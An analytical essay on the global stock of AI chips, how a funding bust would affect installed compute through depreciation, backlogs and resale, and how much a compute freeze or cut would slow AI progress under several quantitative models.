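By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s, triple the total a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Fewer chips were running at that point, because installation takes time. The running chips were equivalent to about 16 million H100s if chips start work one quarter after the sale, or about 12 million if they take two quarters.

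The stock kept growing in 2026, though a little more slowly. Epoch AI estimated in a *Data Insights* entry on 18 November that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold over a year. At that rate, the total would reach about 52 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2026. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about 6-fold in 2023. Epoch AI also found signs of a further slowdown, but they weren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

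Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the source of these figures, counts chips once delivered, whether or not anyone has installed them, and doesn't subtract retired ones. Ignoring retirements makes little difference during a boom because most of the stock is new. If the stock was 52 million, chip makers sold about 32 million of it in 2026, 13 million in 2025 and 7 million earlier.

The age of the chips would matter much more in a bust. The table starts from 52 million H100 equivalents and assumes that chips work at full strength for either three or six years and then stop. Purchases end in two columns and fall by half, to 16 million H100 equivalents a year, in the other two.

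| End of year | No purchases, three-year life | No purchases, six-year life | Half the purchases, three-year life | Half the purchases, six-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 52 million | 52 million | 52 million | 52 million |
| 2027 | 45 million | 52 million | 61 million | 68 million |
| 2028 | 32 million | 52 million | 64 million | 84 million |
| 2029 | 0 | 52 million | 48 million | 100 million |
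| 2030 | 0 | 45 million | 48 million | 109 million |

If purchases stopped completely, 62% of the computing power would remain after two years, even with short-lived chips. If purchases halved, the stock would still grow for two years under either assumption about chip lifespan, so the bust would at first look like slower growth. If chips last only three years, the stock would then shrink in 2029, when the large number of chips bought in 2026 retire.

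In the long run, the stock settles at yearly purchases multiplied by how long a chip lasts. Keeping it at 52 million H100 equivalents would take purchases of about 17 million a year if chips last three years, or about 9 million if they last six. Purchases could therefore fall by a little under half in the first case, or by nearly three-quarters in the second, without the stock eventually shrinking.

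The table counts computing power, and spending could fall by a larger percentage. Because a dollar buys about 30% more computing power each year, a company that halved its chip budget would buy only about 35% less in the first year than it did the year before. Epoch AI expects that if spending stayed level, the stock of computing power would keep growing for years.

### Whether chips last three years or six

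Most of the argument over the life of AI chips is about company accounts. Companies spread the cost of a server over the years they expect to use it, and a longer period makes their profits look larger. *Depreciation* (2025), a post on DSHR's Blog, collects the figures, mainly from The Economist. Microsoft lengthened the period from four years to six in 2022, and Google's parent company did the same in 2023. Amazon moved from five years to six in 2024, then went back to five for some equipment, a change it expected to cut its 2025 operating profit by $700 million. Jim Chanos, an investor known for betting against companies, wrote that if Meta's chips really last two to three years, most of its profits are "materially overstated".

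Both sides have a financial interest, since the companies want higher profits and Chanos makes money when share prices fall. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, also had one when he said in March 2025 that once the newer Blackwell chips shipped in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away". Hopper is the generation that includes the H100.

The market has since gone against Huang. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that rents for old H100s had begun to rise sharply because demand was filling every available chip, although people had expected chips to be useful for three to five years and their rents to fall as they aged. Epoch AI estimates that chip rents rose about 30% in the first months of 2026.

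The rise in H100 rents is good evidence that three-year-old chips can still be valuable, but weak evidence about six-year-old ones. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold only about 39,000 H100-type chips in 2022, against 890,000 in 2023 and 2.7 million in 2024, so a typical H100 was about two years old when rents rose. Rents also rose during a boom, and a bust might remove the demand that raised them.

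The effect of a bust also depends on why chips go out of use. Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton University, says that AI chips lose their economic value within a few years as they fall behind newer ones, and that heavy use wears them out quickly. A bust would do little to slow wear, so if chips mostly break, the three-year columns are the better guide. But if owners mostly retire working chips in favor of better ones, a bust would keep chips in use longer, because fewer improved chips would arrive to replace them.

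### What it costs to keep old chips running

*Depreciation*, whose author was at Nvidia when the company started, argues that a chip is obsolete when its earnings no longer cover its electricity. The test comes from Bitcoin mining, where companies wrote off their machines over five years although one estimate put their economic life at 16 months. The comparison probably understates how long AI chips stay useful. Mining machines compete for a fixed supply of coins, so each new machine reduces what the old ones earn, whereas the amount of work for AI chips can grow.

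An H100 draws about 700 watts, and a data centre uses roughly twice as much power as the chips inside it, so each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts. If electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running the chip costs 14 cents an hour in electricity. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour for its H800s. Rent would have to fall by more than 90% from that level before it failed to cover the electricity. Staff, repairs and the building cost money too, but the owner could still cut prices a lot before switching the chip off.

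Replacing old chips just to save electricity would rarely pay either. If a new chip costs $50,000, lasts five years and does the work of three H100s, its purchase price alone comes to $1.14 an hour, while the electricity for the three H100s costs 42 cents an hour. In a boom, a company may still make the swap because it can't get enough power to run both the old and new chips, but that shortage should ease in a bust.

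Some owners would also have to pay to close their data centres. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*, nearly 30 American states have proposed or approved new electricity rates for large customers such as data centres, and some regulators are working on exit fees for those that shut before their contracts end.

A chip can therefore be worth running even if buying it bankrupted its owner. An Nvidia B200 cost about $50,000 in late 2024, and by September 2025 the cheapest ones rented for $2.80 an hour. At that price, the owner needs two years of constant use to earn back the purchase price, not counting power. An owner who borrowed the money and loses customers after one year could easily go bankrupt, but the chip would work just as well for the next owner.

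### Chips and data centres already on the way

A bust would begin with a lot of hardware sold but not yet running. At the end of 2025, this backlog was between 4 and 8 million H100 equivalents, a fifth to two-fifths of everything sold. Installing it would cost far less than buying it did, so the amount of hardware in use would probably keep rising for a quarter or two after new orders stopped.

Data centres under construction are less certain to add computing power. Epoch AI estimated how long each kind of project takes, in an essay that uses figures from mid-2025:

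| Project | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Renting chips | Almost none |
| Buying tens of thousands of chips | About half a year |
| Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | About 2 years |
| Building a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

Projects vary a lot around these figures. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, while Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion project in Louisiana to take four or five years.

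Buying chips takes much less time than constructing the building, so a half-built data centre probably has few of its chips on order. The chips and the servers around them make up more than half of a new data centre's cost, so an owner short of money could finish the building and leave it partly empty. Companies also build the largest sites in phases, which lets them complete the first buildings and abandon the rest. McLaren counted $64 billion of planned investment as halted in the third quarter of 2026, which suggests that owners do give up on projects even while total spending is rising.

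Chips on order and sites near completion would therefore add to the stock of hardware for perhaps a year. Projects in their early stages would add much less, whatever their owners had announced. A company that started building again after the bust would face the same delays, waiting a year or more for its first new computing power.

### Moving chips into training

A developer can enlarge its training runs without buying more chips by using those that now serve customers or run experiments. Epoch AI estimated that this could let leading developers keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one to two years after growth in their total computing had slowed. Epoch was considering a slowdown caused by longer construction times, in which developers would still be adding chips.

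Suppose a developer's compute is frozen at 100 units. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half its compute to serve users and half for research and development in 2025, so suppose this developer uses 50 units for each. If final training runs take a tenth of the research and development half, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, they use 5 units. The developer could raise that to 25 only by taking 20 units from other uses.

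If all 20 units come from experiments, the developer has 25 left for testing ideas instead of 45. By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, it would then find better methods at about three-quarters of its old speed. If the 20 units come from serving customers, the developer loses 40% of its capacity to serve them, and the revenue that goes with it, when money is already short. In return, it gets a much larger training run, which would benefit more from methods whose compute savings grow with scale.

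Another fivefold increase would take 125 units, more than the developer has. The shift works only once because it raises the share of compute that goes to training, which can't exceed 100%. The one to two years that Epoch AI estimates would probably also be shorter in a freeze. If a developer's total compute were still doubling each year, growing its training runs fivefold a year for one to two years would mean raising the training share to about 2.5 to 6 times its starting level. If total compute stayed flat, the same increase in share would sustain that growth for only about 7 to 14 months.

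A bust might even move chips away from training. Customers pay for the compute they use, while a training run earns nothing until the model is finished, so a developer running out of cash has good reason to cut training first. OpenAI would be under particular pressure because it rents chips mostly on long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Those contracts would keep its chips available for several years, but it would have to keep paying for them. Google and Meta own most of their chips and could move some to training from other work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. That work brings in much of their income, though, so they would move only some of the chips it uses.

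Developers could also take a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's central estimates for the five best-equipped American laboratories add up to about 6 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, less than half of the world's running stock. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of that stock. If they could pay to double their share, their compute would double without any growth in the total.

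A company that can't use its AI hardware can rent it to another. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Second Thoughts says xAI couldn't make use of Colossus 1 itself.

Much of the world's stock of AI chips is also in data centres large enough for big training runs. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute, an average of well over 100,000 H100 equivalents per site. Chips spread across many small data centres would be harder to use for a single run, because data moves much more slowly between sites than within one.

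### Who would get the leftover chips

The optimistic view is that a bust would make chips cheap and spread them among more researchers, who could pay lower rents or buy second-hand chips from lenders whose borrowers had defaulted. *Depreciation* gives an example of a borrower who defaults a year after receiving its chips, with the next generation six months away. A lender that spread the cost over five years would value the chips at 80% of their purchase price, but the author thinks a buyer would offer about 20%. If he is right, a B200 that cost $50,000 would sell for about $10,000, which the buyer could earn back in about five months at the old rent.

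According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Kshirsagar doubts that newcomers could challenge the technology giants by buying three-year-old chips at bargain prices, because the giants can easily afford the latest hardware.

Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Most of these companies have other large businesses, so they could keep their chips through a bust, or use them themselves, instead of selling them cheaply. Bryce Elder, a financial journalist quoted in *Depreciation*, noted in 2025 that smaller providers had driven average rents down while the prices charged by Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle had hardly changed. He suggested that the large companies might be waiting for cheaper providers to go bankrupt, and that these bankruptcies would put many AI start-ups out of business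 because they can't pay the full cost of computing.

How much hardware stayed in use would depend largely on what caused the bust. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reported in November that demand for chips still exceeded supply. If investors stopped funding new data centres while customers kept using AI as much as before, the existing chips would stay busy and rents would stay high. Cheap chips would be much more likely if customers spent less than expected, because there would then be too little paid work to keep all the chips busy.

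Researchers would need only a small part of the stock. If the big five companies' share hasn't changed, everyone else owns about 15 million of the estimated 52 million H100 equivalents. If bankruptcies put 1% of those 15 million on the market, that would be 150,000, enough for more than 70 clusters the size of the one that trained DeepSeek-V3. At a fifth of the new H100 price of about $25,000, the 2,048 chips in one such cluster would cost about $10 million, and the electricity about $2.5 million a year at the rate above. That excludes networking and a building, but a rich university or a group of them could afford it.

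So both views may be right about different things. Cheap chips would help small groups invent methods and reproduce existing capabilities, since about half of the innovations Barnett studied needed no more computing than training GPT-2 did. But groups with a few thousand chips would have little chance of training the world's best model while Google still had millions.

After the dot-com crash, newcomers could buy unused fibre-optic cable at bargain prices and use it for decades. Anyone who bought three-year-old AI chips after a bust could use them for about three more years if the cloud companies' accounts are right, but might have to start replacing them immediately if Chanos is right.

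## How much would AI progress slow after a bust?

If a bust froze the computing available to developers, AI progress, measured in doublings of effective compute, would probably run at about a quarter of its old speed over the next three years and then slow further. Other estimates range from more than half the old speed to almost nothing, mostly because people disagree about how much improvements in methods depend on growing compute.

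### If researchers keep finding improvements at the old rate

Suppose that training compute normally grows 4 times a year, and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 a year, which is towards the lower end of the measured rates. Effective compute then grows 12-fold a year, or about 3.6 doublings. Better methods supply about 1.6 of those doublings, so their share of progress is:

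ln 3 / (ln 3 + ln 4) = 44%

If compute stops growing but researchers keep finding algorithmic improvements as fast as before, progress continues at 44% of its old pace. If the freeze in compute also halves the rate at which they find improvements, progress falls to 22% of its old pace.

The result depends heavily on how fast better methods reduce the compute needed, and Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions behind estimates of this rate could change them by close to an order of magnitude. If better methods halved the compute needed each year, a freeze would leave 33% of the old pace. If they cut it tenfold a year, which was Anson Ho's best guess, it would leave 62%. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, assumes that efficiency rises 5 times a year and compute 2.6 times, which gives 63%.

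Compute growth might also slow without a bust. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors unsure of their returns will pay for smaller steps, and that larger projects take longer to finish. If compute would only have doubled each year anyway, better algorithms would have supplied 61% of the progress. A freeze would slow progress just as much overall, but less of the slowdown would be due to the bust.

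A cut is worse because effective compute drops at once. After a tenfold cut, methods have to improve tenfold before a new training run can match one the developer could have done the day before the cut. If methods improve threefold a year, that takes 2.1 years. If they double every 13 months, the rate Forethought calculated for a fixed scale of compute, it takes 3.6 years. In 2.1 years of normal progress, effective compute would have risen about 180-fold.

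All these figures for cuts assume that the search carries on unharmed, which is unlikely because experiments run on the same chips.

### A model in which better methods need more compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what happens if the search does depend on chips. They measured capability by METR's time horizon, the length of the software tasks that an AI system can complete half the time, where length means how long a person would need. Their first equation is:

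Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon, A is the algorithmic multiplier and C is training compute. F can be almost any smooth function. The time horizon depends only on effective compute, whether a developer gets it from better algorithms or more training compute.

The second equation describes how methods improve, and comes from the economics of research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × K^λ

The left side is how fast A rises, and K is experiment compute. The exponent λ measures how much extra chips speed up the search. If λ is 0.5, a laboratory needs four times the chips to go twice as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of the multiplier:

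growth rate of A ∝ K^λ / A^β

More experiment compute (K) raises the growth rate of methods (A), and every improvement already made lowers it. The growth rate can stay constant only if K^λ and A^β grow equally fast, which means A grows at λ/β times the rate of K. If A grows faster than that, the added difficulty of finding improvements outweighs the added compute, and A's growth slows. With compute growing 4 times a year and methods improving 3 times, steady growth requires λ/β to be ln 3 / ln 4, or about 0.79.

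It remains to combine the two equations. A 1% rise in effective compute lengthens the time horizon by some percentage, γ, so the time horizon grows at γ times the combined growth rates of C and A. If training and experiment compute both grow at the same rate, c, the result is:

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × c

The time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so Whitfill and colleagues conclude that γ must have been constant too. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. If compute stops growing, progress eventually stops too.

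This conclusion follows from the assumption that experiment compute is the only input to research. The model's design also rules out runaway progress from AI researchers working on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues call the compute-only assumption contestable, and in an appendix they add human researchers as a second input. Using estimates for OpenAI, whose staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year, they find that halving the growth of compute would slow the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

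That is a small difference, but it matters more in a freeze. By the same equation, if compute had been growing fourfold each year, progress would settle at about 14% of its old pace instead of stopping. This assumes the company kept hiring at the same rate, which few companies would do in a bust.

### Testing the model on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for each set of methods used to build models, and all the lines should have the same slope. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ mainly in training compute. The researchers estimated the Qwen models' time horizons from benchmark scores and measured the Llama models' on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

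A single slope accounted for about 91% of the variation within families and benchmarks, over roughly four orders of magnitude of compute. The lines flattened slightly at the high end of compute. One possible reason is that Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest had too little text for its size. Correcting for this raised the share of variation explained to 95%. The estimated γ of about 0.45 means that ten times the compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times longer.

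The same slope gives another estimate of algorithmic progress. The time horizon grew faster than compute alone would explain. If better methods account for the rest, they improved about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 37. The interval is wide, but the estimate includes post-training, which Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of text prediction left out.

The test supports the first equation but provides little evidence about the second. It compares models that share the same methods, so it can't show whether methods improve more slowly when experiment compute stops growing. The historical record can't show this either, because compute grew throughout as methods improved. A model in which methods improve with time alone would fit the same data.

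### A forecast with slower growth

Whitfill and colleagues applied their rule to OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute up to 2030, in which compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. AI systems would then complete one-month tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. They would reach 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later than on the old trend.

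Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress needed to reach them falls in the slow period. They would also be longer if the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, since each doubling of compute would then bring less improvement than the one before. In a version of the forecast that allows for this, the delay to one-week tasks grows from two years to seven.

The forecast's dates are already doubtful. The forecast started from a time horizon that doubled every seven months, and METR estimated in January 2026 that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, AI systems might reach one-month tasks before the slowdown in spending began. But in OpenAI's projections the company still bought more compute every year, and a bust would be a much larger shock than that slowdown.

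### The first years of a freeze

Whitfill and colleagues ignore the period in which research adjusts to a new rate of compute growth. That is reasonable while compute is growing fast, because the adjustment takes only months. If compute stops growing, the adjustment takes years, and those are the years that matter for estimating the effects of a bust.

If K stays fixed, the second equation becomes dA/dt = g × A^(1−β), with A starting at 1 and g as the growth rate on the day the freeze begins. Its solution is:

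A = (1 + βgt)^(1/β)

With methods improving threefold a year, g is ln 3, or about 1.1. If β is 1, constant effort adds the same amount of efficiency every year, as in the case described earlier, and the multiplier reaches 4.3 after three years instead of 27.

Progress slows less if β is smaller. METR uses a range of 0.3 to 1, which Kwa describes as an educated guess, like his other inputs. After a three-year freeze, the multiplier is 7.0 if β is 0.5 and 9.9 if β is 0.3.

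β should also fit past growth. The growth rates above require λ/β to be 0.79, so β is λ divided by 0.79. One estimate, made for a model described below, is that ten times the experiment compute would make research 2.5 times as productive, which puts λ at about 0.4 and β at about 0.5. Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb that λ is 0.5 puts β at 0.63. Both values of β are probably too low, because they are based on attributing all the past growth in research effort to compute, when the number of researchers was growing too. If so, a bust that also stopped hiring would slow progress more than the formula shows with β at 0.5.

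Under the formula, the two percentages from the simple arithmetic apply at different times. On the first day of a freeze, a laboratory still has the same chips and researchers, so methods improve at the old rate and progress runs at 44% of normal. The rate of improvement then falls because improvements get harder to find and the laboratory has no additional chips to compensate. It halves after 1/(βg) years, which is 11 months if β is 1, 22 months if β is 0.5 and three years if β is 0.3. Progress then runs at 22% of normal.

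Averaged over the first three years, progress runs at 26% of its old pace if β is 0.5 and 20% if β is 1.

### When the freeze begins

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a larger model that simulates how quickly AI systems could take over AI research, produces a similar result and shows how much depends on the date. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that earlier published the *AI 2027* scenario. One of the model's milestones is the automated coder. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

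One of the model's developers used it to test what happens if training and experiment compute stop growing. With the settings preferred by Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, the automated coder arrives in 2030 if compute keeps growing. If compute stops growing at the start of 2027, the automated coder arrives in 2039, so three years of progress take twelve. If compute stops growing at the start of 2029, it arrives in March 2031, after about 2.2 years instead of 1.2.

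The fourfold figure comes from two reductions of about half each. Growth in training compute, which normally accounts for roughly half of progress, stops at once. Better methods account for the other half, and they improve more slowly over time. The developer estimated that about 70% of the growth in research effort comes from experiment compute and the rest from people. Without that 70%, software efficiency growth would gradually fall towards 30% of what it would have been, averaging about half over the twelve years.

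The date matters so much because a freeze takes away future growth and leaves developers with everything they have already built. One reason is that a freeze in 2029 comes after two more years of buying chips, so researchers have a much larger stock to work with from then on. Another is the distance left to go. The slowdown gets worse each year, so a short distance takes somewhat longer and a long one takes very much longer. In the formula above, with β at 0.5, progress that would normally take one year takes 4.5 years in a freeze, and progress that would normally take two years takes 20. (These are harsher than the AI Futures results, partly because the formula gives the laboratory no new staff and no help from AI.)

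The developer also expected compute growth to slow to about 2 times a year by the end of the decade, so a later freeze would remove less growth.

The group has since changed its forecasts, so the 2039 and 2031 dates are outdated. In its first update of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts slightly earlier again. A simple method it published then shows why the date is so close. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes programmers about twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that the automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20 times. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

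If the automated coder is due in mid-2028, a freeze at the start of 2027 would come a year and a half earlier. That is closer to the 2029 case than to the 2027 case in the original calculation, so the delay would probably be a few years at most, not nine. A real freeze would also start later than the bust, because chips already ordered would keep arriving.

Another change in August has the opposite effect. The older version applied each software improvement to all the training a developer had ever done. In the new version, a developer benefits from a better method only by training with it, which takes compute, so a compute shortage should slow progress more. The group's forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they don't account for a bust.

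### Help from AI researchers

AI systems that do research could keep progress going during a freeze, and both models include them. In METR's, AI takes over a growing fraction of research tasks, and people work only on the rest. Kwa's median forecast is that AI will automate 99% of AI research in 2032. He thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless somebody slows AI deliberately or progress hits a wall. But his description of a wall includes slower growth in compute and human labour from about 2030, and a bust could cause that slowdown sooner.

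His model gives human and AI labour between 12% and 35% of the weight in research, and compute the rest. With those weights, making researchers ten times as productive speeds up research by a factor of at most 2.2. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI that gives labour about 67%, which would raise the factor to nearly 5. This gap reflects the dispute over how easily labour can replace compute.

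Most of METR's simulations also have compute growing throughout. Kwa found that the weight given to labour hardly changed his projected dates, because labour and compute both grew quickly. If compute were frozen, only labour would grow, and the weight would matter a lot.

### The view that progress would at most halve

Some people expect a much smaller slowdown. In a discussion of Epoch AI's study of image-recognition models, a commentator on AI safety argued that even a permanent ban on training runs larger than today's would at most about double the time until very advanced AI. The commentator reasoned that better methods had contributed about as much to progress as extra compute and data, and more on harder tasks. Researchers find those methods through many small experiments, so a limit on large runs would hardly slow that work.

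If compute stopped growing after a bust and methods kept improving at their old rate, the slowdown would depend on how much of the earlier progress came from methods. If methods had supplied half, the same progress would take twice as long. If compute had been growing fourfold a year and methods improving threefold, it would take 2.3 times as long. If methods had been improving tenfold a year, it would take only 1.6 times as long.

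The first disagreement with the AI Futures result is about experiment compute. A critic told the commentator that methods improve because researchers use compute for trial and error, so they would stop improving once compute stagnated. The commentator replied that a ban on the largest runs was a different scenario, because total compute would keep growing and getting cheaper. That is a good answer for a ban but not for a bust, which would restrict small experiments as well as large runs. Anyone who applies the "at most double" estimate to a bust has to assume that the search for better methods doesn't need more chips each year.

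The other disagreement is about whether methods found in small runs work in large ones. The commentator thought that researchers usually test an idea at small scale, extrapolate, and know fairly well how it will perform in a big run before trying it. Others in the discussion doubted that this always works. As an example, they recalled that storing a model's numbers with less precision worked much better above a certain size.

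The experiments described earlier support the doubters. Josephson puts the gains from methods that need scale at 10 to 50 times or more, far above the 3.5 times that he and his colleagues got from three methods that work in small models. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which summarizes the work by Gundlach and colleagues, puts the total gains that don't depend on scale at less than tenfold over about a decade. Spread over ten years, that is at most 1.26-fold a year. If nothing else improved during a freeze, progress would run at no more than 9% of its old pace.

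That is probably too pessimistic, because those experiments leave out better data and post-training, and the speedrun contestants found large gains on fixed hardware. At the 13-month doubling time, progress in a freeze would continue at 26% of its old pace. But researchers achieved even that doubling time while their stock of chips for experiments was growing. If the search for better methods then slowed as in the formula, with β at 0.5, methods would improve 3.8-fold in three years and progress would average 18% of its old pace.

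The equations above all use a single multiplier, A, for every size of training run, so they don't account for gains that depend on scale. Epoch AI lists the same simplification among the limitations of *GATE* (2025), its model of how AI could affect the economy. When gains depend on scale, a freeze slows progress more than the equations show, and a cut slows it even more.

### Slower growth, a freeze and a cut

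The table shows the results after three years for each size of bust. It assumes that compute normally grows by a factor of 4 each year and methods improve by a factor of 3, and that a bust changes training and experiment compute in the same proportion. Effective compute starts at 1. The percentages show average progress as a share of the normal pace. λ is 0.4 when β is 0.5 and 0.79 when β is 1, so that both versions reproduce the normal rate without a bust.

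| Size of bust | Compute | Search unharmed | Search slows, β = 0.5 | Search slows, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ×4 a year | 1,728 (100%) | 1,728 (100%) | 1,728 (100%) |
| Slower growth | ×2 a year | 216 (72%) | 101 (62%) | 75 (58%) |
| Freeze | Level | 27 (44%) | 7.0 (26%) | 4.3 (20%) |
| Cut by half | Halves, then level | 13.5 (35%) | 2.5 (12%) | 1.5 (5%) |
| Cut by nine-tenths | Falls to a tenth, then level | 2.7 (13%) | 0.28 (none) | 0.15 (none) |

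Progress slows least in the slower-growth row. Doubling each year is half the normal growth rate in this table, so Whitfill and colleagues' rule would put progress at 50% of its normal rate. The table's figures are higher because the search for better algorithms takes a few years to slow down. If a bust only halved chip purchases, as in the earlier calculation of the installed stock, AI would stay in or near this row for a year or two.

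The middle column seems the best guide to a freeze or a cut. Its β fits researchers' judgements about how much chips speed up their work, and its result for a freeze is close to the AI Futures Model's fourfold slowdown. But the agreement with that model is weaker evidence than it looks, because the column's estimate of λ came from the AI Futures researchers.

A developer can do better than the table's figures for a while by moving chips from other work into training, but that leaves fewer chips for serving customers or running experiments.

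The last row is especially uncertain because developers would keep their existing models after a cut. The table assumes that every training run starts from scratch, so a developer with a tenth of its chips can't train a better model until its methods have improved tenfold. That takes nearly ten years if the search for better methods slows with β at 0.5. In practice, the developer could keep training its best existing model on its remaining chips, and the model would improve slowly from the first day.

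A calculation of this kind treats training as one continuous run that never restarts. After a cut by a factor of k, progress eventually settles at a speed lower than in a plain freeze by a factor of:

k^((λ + β) / (1 + β))

The cut slows the search directly, through λ, and also indirectly. To reach a given capability with fewer chips, the developer needs better methods, so by that point it has already used up more of the easy improvements. If improvements never get harder to find, β is 0 and only the direct effect remains. With λ at 0.4, a tenfold cut then makes progress 2.5 times slower. At the same λ, progress is 4 times slower if β is 0.5, and ten times slower if improvements get harder extremely fast.

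In simulations with a version of the AI Futures Model that trains continuously in this way, progress was a median of about 6 times slower after a tenfold cut than under a freeze, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The median was about 5 when the cut came two years before the automated coder. If a freeze alone leaves about a quarter of the old pace, that cut would leave about a twentieth.

Even this may be too optimistic for a developer that has lost most of its chips. Some improvements, such as a new network design, require training a new model from scratch, and a company left with a tenth of its computing power might have to keep extending an old model instead.
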